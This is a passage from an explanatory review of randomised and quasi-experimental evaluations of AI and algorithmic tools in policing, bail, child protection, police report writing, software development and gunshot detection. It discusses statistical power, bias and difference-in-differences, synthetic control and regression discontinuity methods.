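- In marked-car districts, officers got the same briefing, and a marked police car also patrolled the forecast areas exclusively.
- In unmarked-car districts, the dedicated car was unmarked and its officers often wore plain clothes.

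The property crime phase ran for three months in the summer of 2015, from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. each day. The researchers then randomised the districts again for a three-month violent crime phase, from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. The software picked three cells in each district for every shift, each 500 feet on a side. Officers could hardly avoid driving through neighbouring streets, so the researchers also counted crimes in the surrounding cells.

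| Condition | Property crime compared with control | 95% interval | Violent crime compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 11% higher | 57% lower to 175% higher | 56% higher |
| Marked car | 31% lower | 73% lower to 78% higher | 24% higher |
| Unmarked car | 13% higher | 57% lower to 184% higher | 4% higher |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Ratcliffe and colleagues describe the marked-car result as modest evidence of a benefit, which seems a little generous, since the interval includes both a reduction of nearly three-quarters and a substantial increase. But a visible police car could plausibly deter crime, and property crime in those districts also appeared lower in the eight hours after the car left, although that difference was not significant either.

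Even if the 31% is right, the practical effect is small. The forecast areas in the five control districts had a total of 68 property crimes during the whole phase, about one per district per week. A 31% reduction would prevent about one crime for every 20 eight-hour shifts that a car spent on patrol, not counting any benefit after the shift ended.

Unmarked cars may have failed because residents learned to recognise them, which officers suspected because the same few models kept circling the same few streets. The researchers had also put the software at a disadvantage. They required it to select exactly three cells in every district, however little crime the district had. They also made it vary its selections slightly, because officers in another city had found it boring to visit the same places repeatedly.

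### How many crimes does a trial need?

Suppose a control group expects C crimes and a treated group of the same size expects 20% fewer, or 0.8C. If crimes happen independently, the variance of each count equals its expected value, so the difference between them has a variance of C + 0.8C = 1.8C. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the expected difference must be about 2.8 times its standard deviation:

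0.2C = 2.8 × √(1.8C)

C = 2.8² × 1.8 ÷ 0.2² ≈ 350

A trial therefore needs about 350 expected crimes in its control group to have a good chance of detecting a 20% reduction. The table shows the smallest reduction that each trial could reliably detect, found by reversing this calculation from its counts.

| Trial | Crimes in the control group | Smallest reduction detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
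| Los Angeles, whole divisions | 2,065 | 9% |
| Shreveport, whole districts | about 900 | 13% |
| Philadelphia, property crime in forecast areas | 68 | 43% |
| Philadelphia, violent crime in forecast areas | 24 | 66% |

These figures are too optimistic for Shreveport and Philadelphia, because crimes in the same district are not independent. If a factory closes or a prolific burglar goes to prison, the whole district's figures can change. Because of this clustering, 300 crimes in one district provide much less information than 300 spread over many districts. After accounting for month-to-month variation in each district, RAND calculated that crime in Shreveport would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to detect the change with 80% power. The trial's actual tests had between 10% and 30% power. In Philadelphia, the uncertainty around the marked-car result is about two and a half times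 as large as an estimate based on the counts alone.

Clustering also makes this problem hard to fix. In *Was the pope to blame?*, Taylor and Ratcliffe simulated other ways of running the Philadelphia trial. They looked only at the forecast cells, where the marked car appeared to cut the share of shifts with a property crime by 60%. Even with an effect that large, the trial had only about 14% power. Doubling the length of the property phase would have left power at 14%, because each group would still have had only five districts. Using the marked car in all 15 treated districts would have raised it to 24%, and running the trial in a city with 4.6 times as many districts would have raised it to 32%. Of the single changes they tried, only making the forecast areas 15 times larger raised power above 80%, to 85%. That assumes patrols would be just as effective over the larger areas, which would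 presumably require many more cars.

Predictive policing products are attractive mainly because they flag boxes small enough for a patrol car to realistically cover, but these boxes contain so little crime that a trial can barely measure whether the patrols work. The Los Angeles trial largely avoided this problem by counting crime across whole divisions and randomising hundreds of days.

### Did arrests become more racially biased?

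A common objection to predictive policing is that police records partly reflect where officers have looked for crime. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* describes a simulation in which researchers fed drug-arrest records from Oakland, California, into an algorithm like PredPol's. The algorithm would have concentrated patrols in mostly Black neighbourhoods, where earlier enforcement had been heaviest. The Los Angeles trial used reports of burglary and vehicle crime, which depend more on victims and less on officers' choices.

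Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests on algorithm days and analyst days. In Southwest, the division with the most arrests, Black people made up 66% of those arrested on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. Across the three divisions, the Black, Latino and white shares of arrests did not differ significantly between the two, and total arrests differed little.

Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days. In the Southwest boxes, officers arrested 158 Black people on algorithm days and 71 on analyst days, compared with six white people on each type of day. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm picking places with more crime, and arrests per reported crime were indeed similar or lower in its boxes. This is reasonable, but residents of those blocks still saw many more arrests.

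The test inside the boxes was also weak. In the Southwest boxes, Black people made up 70% of arrests on analyst days and 76% on algorithm days. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points lower on algorithm days to 17 higher, so a worrying increase remains possible.

Several kinds of bias would not show up in this comparison. If officers were equally biased on both kinds of day, the shares would match. The data cover arrests but not stops or searches that ended without one. And if patrols gradually distorted the crime records, both maps would draw on those records, so comparing days could miss the effect. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge the first two limits and warn that the results may not apply to systems that use arrests or personal information. Two of the study's three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, co-founded PredPol.

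### The forecast, the patrol and the combination

The Los Angeles and Kent trials provide good evidence that an algorithm can choose small areas with more crime than those chosen by an analyst. The Philadelphia trial compared forecasts and patrols together against ordinary policing, so if the marked car reduced property crime, the trial cannot show whether the forecast contributed. A car sent to three blocks chosen by an experienced sergeant might have done as well. Telling officers about the forecasts without giving them a dedicated car produced no sign of a benefit.

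The Shreveport trial and the Los Angeles patrol trial come closest to isolating the forecast's effect, because their control groups also had targeted patrols. Neither showed a clear advantage from using the forecast. In Shreveport, differences in tactics and hours make the comparison harder to interpret. But when officers there looked at newly issued maps, they told RAND's researchers that they already knew where the hot spots were.

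The Los Angeles accuracy figures help explain why a better forecast might make so little difference. In Southwest, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%. Even if patrols had prevented every crime inside the boxes, switching to the algorithm would have prevented only another 2.6% of the division's crimes. For a larger benefit, patrols would also have to deter crime in the surrounding streets. Earlier studies of concentrated patrols have often found this effect, but the analyst's patrols would presumably produce some of it too.

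Evidence from elsewhere is inconclusive. The R Street Institute reports that crime fell by 8% and 9% in two zones of Atlanta that piloted PredPol in 2013, while it rose in the others. This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but there were only two pilot zones, and nothing suggests they were chosen at random. A 2024 review screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that were randomised field trials and accounted for crime moving elsewhere. By then Los Angeles had dropped PredPol and Chicago had dropped its forecasts of who would be involved in violence.

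RAND recommends a trial in which both groups use the same tactics for the same number of hours, and only the method of choosing hot spots differs. If the true advantage of an algorithm is the gap between the two Los Angeles estimates, 7.4% and 3.5%, the trial would need nearly 10,000 crimes in the control group to detect it with 80% power. That is about five times as many as Los Angeles recorded on its 261 analyst days.

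## Do AI tools improve the work of the people who use them?

Some AI tools help professionals judge cases or write. Researchers can test such a tool by supplying it in some cases and withholding it in others, and they have done this for bail decisions, child protection, police reports and software development. The child protection trial found signs of a benefit, but the trials with judges and police officers found no clear improvement. The best-known software trial found that AI slowed developers down, but it tested tools from early 2025, so its result is now mainly of historical interest.

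### Bail decisions in Dane County

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge or court commissioner decides whether the person can go home on a signed promise to return or must first deposit cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment is meant to help with this decision. Based on the person's age and criminal record, it scores the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A formula, the Decision Making Framework (DMF), combines these with local policy to recommend cash bail or release. This points system is simple by today's standards, but it raises the same question as newer tools about whether judges decide better when they have a forecast.

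In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores only for even-numbered cases. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that the scores moved judges' decisions modestly in the recommended direction. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, judges released 45% without bail when they had the scores, compared with 58% when they did not. But 28% of people in the cases with scores committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other cases, and the difference was not statistically significant. The scores also had no significant effect on violent crime,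 missed court dates, days in jail before trial or racial disparities. Counts that Imai and colleagues published earlier for the first 1,891 cases give a 95% interval for the effect on new crime of about 5 fewer to 3 more people per hundred.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the scores did not separate risky people from safe ones very well, since people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. The other is that bail itself has little effect. They estimate that it would deter only about 5% of people from misbehaving and make no difference to the rest.

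If the second explanation is right, the scores could not have reduced misbehaviour much. Suppose they lead judges to impose bail on an extra 13 people in every hundred, and bail deters 5% of those 13. That prevents misbehaviour by 0.65 people per hundred, far too few for this trial to detect. The scores also rank people by risk, not by how likely bail is to deter them.

Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from January 2020, four years before the trial's final report, staff would print the scores for all eligible defendants in custody. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* acknowledges that the trial found no improvement in outcomes, but still says commissioners may use the scores.

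### The outcomes that jail hides

Judges' mistakes are hard to count because some of them can't be observed. If a judge releases someone who then commits a burglary, the mistake is on record. But someone who stays in jail because he can't pay bail has no chance to commit a burglary or miss court, so nobody learns what he would have done if released. If he pays bail and goes home, the money at stake may change his behaviour, so nobody learns what he would have done without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

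*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that random assignment solves part of this problem. The paper counts two kinds of mistake. A release is mistaken if the person is released without bail and commits a new crime, and bail is unnecessary if the person would have committed no new crime without it. The table gives the figures needed for this method, calculated from the counts that Imai and colleagues published.

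| Per hundred people | Judge without scores | Judge with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, no new crime | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| Released without bail, new crime | 22.4 | 21.3 |
| Given cash bail | 25.2 | 25.6 |

Let N be the number of people per hundred who would commit no new crime if released without bail. Nobody knows N, but because of the random assignment it should be about the same in both groups. Unnecessary bail per hundred people is then

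without scores: N − 52.4

with scores: N − 53.1

and N cancels out when we subtract one from the other. With the scores, judges imposed unnecessary bail on about 0.7 fewer people per hundred and mistakenly released about 1.1 fewer. That adds up to nearly two fewer mistakes per hundred, but the 95% interval runs from about 9 fewer to 6 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a slightly updated version of the same data and also found no significant improvement.

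The effect was small partly because judges' decisions already matched 70% of the recommendations when they could not see them, compared with 76% when they could.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the algorithm's recommendations automatically. They could only calculate a range, because the trial had no group in which this was done, and the outcome of release is unknown when the judge imposed bail on someone the algorithm would have released. They still concluded that following the algorithm would have led to unnecessary bail for more people than the judge's decisions did. The algorithm recommended bail in about 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in about 25%.

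Whether the judge or the algorithm is better therefore depends on how bad each mistake is. If unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release, the data favour the judge. At lower ratios the comparison is inconclusive, and the data did not favour the algorithm at any ratio the researchers tried. Llama 3, an open language model they also tested, made similarly harsh decisions, but it dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to what current models would do.

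Other courts seem to have had similar experiences. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research on algorithms in criminal courts and concludes that the algorithms have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Child protection in Colorado

American child protection agencies receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year and cannot visit every family. In one large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate, and they choose about 30%. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested whether a risk score would help the teams choose.

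The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether the agency will place a child in foster care within two years. It is based mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and does not use the new allegation. Given one child who later went into foster care and one who did not, the first has the higher predicted risk about 76% of the time.

Between November 2020 and March 2022, a trial covering 4,681 children randomly determined, for each household, whether the team could look up the score. Families kept their assignment if they were reported again. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

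Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records. This was a good choice because the agency's own records depend partly on whom its workers decide to visit. Without the score, there were about 17 injury admissions per hundred children. Access to the score reduced that by 3.4, or 21%, with a 95% interval from a reduction of about 7 to one just above zero. They also combined injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect. This index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.10 to almost no change.

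The evidence for a benefit is encouraging but fragile. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the method of combining them. Visits of all six kinds fell, but no single decrease was significant at the 5% level. The six results are also not independent, because one visit can count as more than one kind. When the researchers counted each visit only once, the reduction was 13% and no longer significant at the 5% level. The share of children with extremely high harm scores fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, which looks like a stronger result, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

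When the teams had access to the score, they seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores, without investigating more families overall or more children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6% when it did not. Children the teams decided not to investigate also seemed to come to less harm afterwards, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

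Another visit may have added little for many high-scoring children, since 30% of those with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. In line with this, teams with access to the score wrote more in their notes about custody, siblings and recent events, and almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases.

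Grimon and Mills estimated how children would have fared if the algorithm had made the decisions alone. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children did slightly better when workers decided with the score's help, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their evidence on harm therefore does not fully support their claim that workers with the tool would outperform automation. Their finding that the tool reduced excessive investigation of Black families is also uncertain, because the sample included only 170 Black children.

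The study is also not fully independent of the tool's developers. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the tool's development, co-leads the research programme that includes the trial, and her centre supplied the scores and the random assignments. The hospital data came from elsewhere, which is reassuring, but an independent trial in another county would be valuable.

### Police reports

Draft One, made by the American company Axon, uses a language model to turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer must check and edit. Axon's publicity quoted an officer whose agency had tried it and reported an 82% cut in writing time. Police departments have made similar claims. In Fort Collins, Colorado, reports took 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, according to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster. Such a comparison could mislead if officers chose to use the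 software for simpler incidents.

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim in Manchester, New Hampshire. The researchers randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual, then measured the time from opening a report to submitting it. The officers wrote 755 reports. The table's first row is the pre-registered analysis, and the other rows are checks the researchers added.

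| Reports included | Average without Draft One | Difference with Draft One | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 111 minutes | 30 minutes shorter | 107 shorter to 48 longer |
| All but the longest 5% | 47 minutes | 3 minutes longer | 4 shorter to 10 longer |
| Under four hours | 51 minutes | 2 minutes longer | 6 shorter to 10 longer |
| Under one hour | 30 minutes | No difference | 3 shorter to 4 longer |

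The first interval is so wide because some reports stayed open for a very long time, perhaps while officers answered calls. This variation gave the main analysis very little chance of detecting the 10-minute saving that Adams and colleagues were looking for. They describe the trial as well powered, but their calculation assumed that report times would have a standard deviation of 47 minutes, and the actual figure was over 500.

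The trial's other analyses are more informative. One includes all the reports but measures the effect as a percentage, which reduces the influence of the longest reports. The estimated saving is about 2%, with a 95% interval from 20% shorter to 20% longer. So the trial provides strong evidence against a saving anywhere near 82%, but Draft One might still have saved 10% or 15%, which a busy department might consider worth paying for.

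The researchers suggest that the saving might be small because many officers already use templates for common incidents, and because much of the work is entering details about witnesses and evidence, which Draft One did not do. A better language model would not remove that work, but a product that also filled in the forms might.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tested Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the deputy chief said they had hoped for significant time savings but had not found them, because officers had to check the drafts. The decision was reasonable given that the department wanted to save time. The test is weaker evidence about Draft One than the Manchester trial, which had a randomised comparison group.

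Another police AI tool may have made things worse. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, quotes Adams as citing a 2025 study in which the tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

### Software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. This result, from METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, attracted the most attention. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and randomly chose whether they could use AI for each of 246 tasks. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%.

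The trial was a narrow test even of the tools available at the time, because it included only 16 people, all working on code they knew unusually well. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reported the opposite result from an earlier trial at Google. In that trial, 96 of the company's engineers worked on a complex task, and those with AI features took about 21% less time, although the confidence interval was wide. Google was testing its own tools, so the result calls for some caution. But both results could be right, since developers who know a project well may have less to gain from AI than people starting on an unfamiliar task.

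METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, but found it hard to get a reliable answer. METR (2026) reports that many more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who refuse are probably those AI helps most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI cuts working time by 50% for half of developers and by 10% for the rest. The average saving is 30%, but if everyone in the first group refuses, the trial will find only 10%.

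METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much more. The refusals suggest that developers valued the tools highly, though the 2025 trial showed that people can like a tool that slows them down. It would be wise to run trials in other professions early, while people are still willing to work without the tool.

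### Why users can misjudge the benefit

The developers in METR's first trial did tasks both with and without AI and still misjudged its effect. Their estimate implies that a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took 80 minutes with it, when it actually took 119. In Manchester, 48% of the officers who had used Draft One told researchers that it saved them time.

In Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, Matt Barter of the Manchester police, one of the researchers, says officers had to think less when they used Draft One and suspects that this felt like saving time. Expectations may also have shaped their impression, because officers who had not used the software rated its effect on speed about as highly as those who had.

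Easier work is a benefit, and an employer might reasonably pay for it if it leaves staff less tired. But it will not put more officers on the street, which is what a department short of staff is likely to want. Axon told Proof News that Draft One had saved officers 2.2 million minutes over 100,000 reports in its first year, or 22 minutes per report. To know how much time was saved, the company would need a good estimate of how long the same reports would have taken without Draft One.

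People can also miss a real benefit. In Colorado, the agency's own records showed no significant change in repeat reports about the same children or in how often the agency removed children from their homes. If the reduction in injuries is real, managers who looked only at those records would probably have concluded that the score was useless.

It is especially difficult to measure the effect of AI that reviews body-camera footage and rates how professionally officers behave. The vendor's ratings are a convenient outcome for a trial because the software can produce them for every recording. But officers who get feedback from the software may learn to use the phrases it rewards without treating anyone better, and a trial that relies on its ratings would count this as an improvement. Ratings by human reviewers who don't know which officers got the feedback would be a better measure, as would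 complaints from the public.

### Why did a score help in one county and not in another?

The Colorado and Dane County trials both gave decision-makers a risk score that they could ignore. Grimon and Mills think the Colorado trial succeeded partly because social workers knew things that the score left out, above all the new allegation. This cannot be the whole explanation, because judges in Dane County also had information that their scores left out. They had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job and family.

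A more important difference may be what each decision could achieve. An investigation can lead to help for a child in danger, whereas bail seems to have changed few people's behaviour. Another difference is that workers in Colorado discussed each family in teams and had to agree on what to do, which may have helped them to question the score and combine it with what they knew. Grimon and Mills could not test this properly, because teams made every decision in their trial. Future trials could test it by randomly assigning cases to teams or individuals.

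## What can be learned when nobody randomised the rollout?

Many American cities have bought gunfire detection systems, and several research teams have used different kinds of quasi-experiment to estimate what the systems achieved.

ShotSpotter, the best-known product, uses microphones on buildings and lampposts. Software classifies loud bangs as gunfire or something else and works out where they came from. A reviewer at the company listens to the recording, and if it sounds like gunfire, police go to the spot. Chicago tried the system in a small area in 2012. Between early 2017 and May 2018, the city extended coverage to 12 of its 22 police districts, starting with those that had the most gun violence.

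### Difference-in-differences

Suppose, with invented numbers, that police in the districts with sensors took 13 minutes to reach an emergency before the installation and 16 minutes after it. In the other districts they took 12 minutes before and 13 after. Comparing the covered districts before and after gives a delay of 3 minutes, and so does comparing the two groups afterwards. Both figures are too high, because police were slowing down everywhere and the covered districts were slower to begin with. Difference-in-differences deals with both problems by subtracting one group's change from the other's:

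effect = (16 − 13) − (13 − 12) = 2 minutes

This assumes common trends, meaning that without the sensors, waits in the covered districts would have grown by the same one minute as elsewhere. The two groups may start at different levels. The assumption could easily fail for shootings in Chicago, because the city expanded the system after a surge in gun violence in 2016 and started with the worst districts. If violence there was going to drop anyway after an unusually bad year, the drop would look like an effect of the sensors.

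Researchers check for common trends with an event study, which estimates the gap between the groups for each month before and after installation. If the gap was already widening before installation, the comparison is not credible. A steady gap before installation is reassuring, although something else could still have happened in the covered districts at the same time.

A staggered rollout, in which places get the system at different times, provides more comparisons but also creates a trap. Suppose the sensors delay other calls by one minute in their first year and two minutes in their second. District A gets them in 2017 and district B in 2018. Between those years the delay grows by one minute in both districts, so an analyst who uses A as the comparison for B will find no effect. The standard regression that researchers used for years makes some comparisons of this kind. Newer methods compare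 each group of districts only with districts that do not yet have the system:

effect on group g in month t = change in group g since just before its installation − change over the same months in districts still without sensors

The analyst then averages these effects over groups and months.

### Slower answers to other emergencies

Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, used Chicago's rollout to study how the alerts affected other emergency calls. For urgent calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and an arrest became 9% less likely. Topper and Ferrazares's 2024 draft, whose main analysis also included residents' calls about gunfire, put the dispatch delay at 23% and reported the same figures for arrivals and arrests.

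In the draft, callers normally waited about five minutes for a dispatch and 13 minutes for an officer to arrive. The sensors added about one minute to the wait for a dispatch and one and a half to two minutes to the wait for an officer. About 3% of urgent calls led to an arrest, so the 9% fall means roughly three fewer arrests per thousand calls.

The alerts probably slowed dispatch by taking up officers' time. Once the rollout was complete, police responded to about 70 alerts a day. Each took around 20 minutes and involved more than three officers on average, or about 75 officer-hours a day in total. Dispatch took 27% longer on days when a district had relatively few officers on duty and 14% longer on days when it had more. Even a perfectly accurate detector would cause these delays if the city did not hire more officers to respond to its alerts.

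Topper and Ferrazares checked their result in several ways. Waits in the two groups of districts did not obviously diverge in the year before installation. Leaving out any one district, or all of 2020, made little difference. Chicago was also opening data centres in police districts and issuing body cameras around the same time, but adjusting for these changes did not alter the conclusion.

Two weaknesses remain. The estimate for arrivals is less secure than the one for dispatch because officers failed to record an arrival time for about 45% of calls. And when the researchers dropped the ten districts that never got sensors, the delays were still positive but no longer clearly different from zero. They attribute this to having about half as much data. Still, the result depends heavily on comparing Chicago's more violent districts with its quieter ones, over years that included the pandemic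 and another surge in violence.

UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that after Chicago switched the sensors off in September 2024, response times fell by 2.36 minutes in areas that had used them and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere. This is consistent with the same explanation.

Detroit installed sensors in some neighbourhoods in March 2021 and in others in October 2022. *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology*, by Davis and colleagues, compares the earlier group with the later one. This design is attractive because the city chose both groups for coverage, so they are probably more alike than Chicago's covered and uncovered districts. Police in Detroit did not take significantly longer to travel to calls. This is consistent with the Chicago result, because over half of Chicago's delay came before an officer set out. Urgent calls unrelated to gunshots also fell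 by about 10% in Detroit's covered neighbourhoods, which may have left officers with more time.

### Synthetic control

Sometimes no single place makes a good comparison. Imagine a district with 40 shootings a month in a city where one uncovered district has 60 and another has 20. Neither resembles it, but a half-and-half mixture of the two averages 40. A synthetic control is a mixture like this, with weights chosen so that it matches the covered district over a long period before the installation:

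estimated outcome without sensors = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₙYₙ

Each Y is the outcome in one uncovered district, and the weights are zero or positive and add up to one. The estimated effect is the actual outcome minus the weighted average of those outcomes.

The method assumes that a mixture which tracked the district before the installation would have kept tracking it afterwards. A close match over several years makes this more believable than a match over several months. Researchers can also run placebo tests, in which they pretend that each uncovered district got the sensors and estimate the "effect". If many of these false effects are as large as the real estimate, the estimate may well be due to chance. The test needs many uncovered districts. With only ten, a useless system would still show the largest estimated effect of the eleven about 9% of the time, so the result could never reach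 the usual 5% threshold.

Close matches for Chicago's covered districts are also hard to find. Those districts had around 80% of the city's shootings, and a weighted average of the other districts can't be more violent than the most violent of them.

In *Gunshot detection technology effect on gun violence in Kansas City, Missouri*, Piza, Hatten and colleagues (2024) largely avoided this difficulty by building the mixture from individual street segments. There are many more segments than districts, so a close match is easier to find. Police collected more ballistic evidence, such as spent cartridge cases, where there were sensors. Residents there made 22% fewer calls about gunfire than residents of the comparison streets, but shootings, gun assaults and armed robberies did not change. The fall in calls is hard to interpret because residents may have stopped phoning the police once they knew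 about the sensors.

### Eleven phases in Chicago

In *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (2024), Connealy, Piza and colleagues examined the 2012 pilot and the ten phases of expansion that followed. Their method, which they call synthetic control, is closer to a staggered difference-in-differences that gives more weight to the comparison districts most like the covered ones. They matched districts on past gun violence, other crime, poverty, arrests and number of street cameras.

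They found no significant effect on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings, other serious gun crimes or residents' calls about gunfire. Police did recover about 11% more guns in the covered districts, by the paper's estimate, but gun recoveries are a process measure, and the increase may partly reflect a wider police campaign against illegal guns.

The finding of "no significant effect" on fatal shootings is still compatible with a reduction of about a quarter. The model uses monthly counts for each district, and its 95% interval runs from 0.7 fewer fatal shootings to 2.5 more, while the covered districts averaged a little under three a month. The paper converts the same estimate into a rise of under 1%, which is hard to reconcile with those monthly counts. Its 11% figure for guns may have a similar problem, so the direction of that result is more trustworthy than its size.

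The results for separate phases show that data from only one or two districts are weak evidence. Across 11 phases and five outcomes, 19 of the 55 estimates were statistically significant, compared with about three expected by chance, but they pointed in both directions. Non-fatal shootings fell significantly in one phase and rose in three. Local events such as gang disputes are a more likely explanation than the same sensors preventing shootings in one district and causing them in another.

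Results were more favourable in Columbia, South Carolina, where *Shootings, seizures, and speed* (Boehme, Olson and colleagues, 2025) found that non-fatal shootings fell in the covered parts of the city relative to the others, while fatal shootings did not change.

| City | Comparison | Violence | Police work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago (Connealy and colleagues) | Districts without sensors at the time | No clear change in shootings | More guns recovered |
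| Kansas City (Piza and colleagues) | Weighted mixture of street segments | No clear change in shootings | More ballistic evidence |
| Detroit (Davis and colleagues) | Neighbourhoods covered 19 months later | Violent crime 6.5% lower, not significant at the 5% level | No change in the share of crimes solved |
| Columbia (Boehme and colleagues) | Areas without sensors | Fewer non-fatal shootings, no change in fatal ones | More guns seized |

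Connealy and colleagues also cite studies from Winston-Salem and Cincinnati that reported falls in gun violence of 24% and 46%, over much smaller areas than Chicago's. The technology may work better in small areas because officers can concentrate on them. But small areas also have fewer shootings, so chance affects the results more.

On the overall evidence, sensors help police find guns and cartridge cases but probably do not greatly reduce shootings. A small reduction is harder to rule out. VerBruggen (2025), in a review for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, argues that even an effect too small to measure might justify the cost in a violent city. Chicago was paying roughly $9 million a year, and its covered districts had about 430 fatal shootings a year. Many people would think the money well spent if it prevented two or three of those deaths, but no study of this kind could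 detect a change that small.

### Did faster help save lives?

Sensors might save people who have been shot by bringing help sooner, even if they prevent no shootings. *Researchers: ShotSpotter helps gunshot victims receive rapid first aid* (University of Chicago Crime Lab, 2024) examined this possibility using shootings close to the borders between police districts with and without sensors. Streets on either side of a border are usually similar, so people shot there should have similar injuries and live similar distances from a hospital.

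Once the sensors were working, the share of victims who died was about 4 percentage points lower on the covered side. Overall, about 17% of victims died, so this is a reduction of nearly a quarter. The covered districts had 2,124 shootings in 2023, and the researchers multiplied:

0.04 × 2,124 ≈ 85 lives a year

They put this as "a 3-in-4 chance that the technology saves about 85 lives per year". The Chicago Tribune's editorial board quoted the analysis in a piece that the Star Tribune reprinted as *Keep ShotSpotter. New data from Chicago leaves no doubt* (2024). But a 3-in-4 chance does leave some doubt, which should be quantified.

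The figure of 85 lives saved a year is a best estimate, and the true number could be much higher or lower. The researchers most likely meant that a 75% confidence interval only just excludes zero. In that case, if the sensors made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in either direction about one time in four. The corresponding 95% interval runs from about 230 lives saved a year to about 60 lost. If they instead meant a 75% chance of any benefit, the evidence is weaker and the interval is wider.

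Neither version shows that the sensors save lives, but neither justifies ignoring the result. A city has to decide whether to pay for the system, and an uncertain chance of saving dozens of people could reasonably be worth $9 million. The usual 5% significance threshold was not designed for spending decisions like this.

There are other reasons for caution. Multiplying by all 2,124 shootings assumes that the effect near the borders holds throughout the districts. The sensors may also have led police to lightly wounded people who would otherwise have gone unrecorded, which would lower the share of victims who died without anyone being saved. Lowering it from 17% to 13% this way would take about 31 extra survivors for every hundred victims who would have been recorded anyway, so this could probably explain only part of the gap. Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from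 Chicago* reports that researchers in Camden, New Jersey, found that faster medical help after ShotSpotter alerts did not affect how many victims died.

The Chicago studies seem to disagree because they measured different things. Connealy and colleagues counted shootings, the Crime Lab looked at whether victims survived, and Topper and Ferrazares measured response times to other emergencies. A system could leave the number of shootings unchanged, help some victims survive, and make other callers wait longer.

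The first two results do overlap on deaths, because

fatal shootings = people shot × share who die

If the number of people shot stayed the same and the share who died fell by a quarter, fatal shootings should have fallen by a quarter too. Connealy and colleagues estimated a rise in fatal shootings, but a fall of a quarter is near the edge of their 95% interval, so both findings could be right, though this is somewhat unlikely.

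A full account should also count people harmed by slower responses. In their draft, Topper and Ferrazares estimate that police reached medical emergencies 69 seconds later. Ambulance crews sometimes wait for police before entering a dangerous scene, so the delay might cause deaths. Nobody has compared the lives saved with any lives lost, and the figure of 85 counts only shooting victims, so it doesn't show whether the city was safer.

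### Regression discontinuity

Comparing cases on either side of a line also works when the line is a cutoff in a score. Many AI systems produce a score and act only when it is above or below some value. People just on either side of the cutoff are nearly identical, but the system treats them differently.

Wisconsin used a system of this kind from 2012 to 2023 to find pupils at risk of leaving school without a diploma. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil and their school to estimate the chance that a pupil aged about 11 to 14 would graduate on time. It also labelled each pupil as low, moderate or high risk, and the state advised schools to help high-risk pupils first.

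*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the system was good at ranking pupils. Among about 215,000 pupils, 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and under 70% at high risk. In pairs where one pupil graduated and the other did not, the system had ranked the graduate as lower-risk about 80% of the time.

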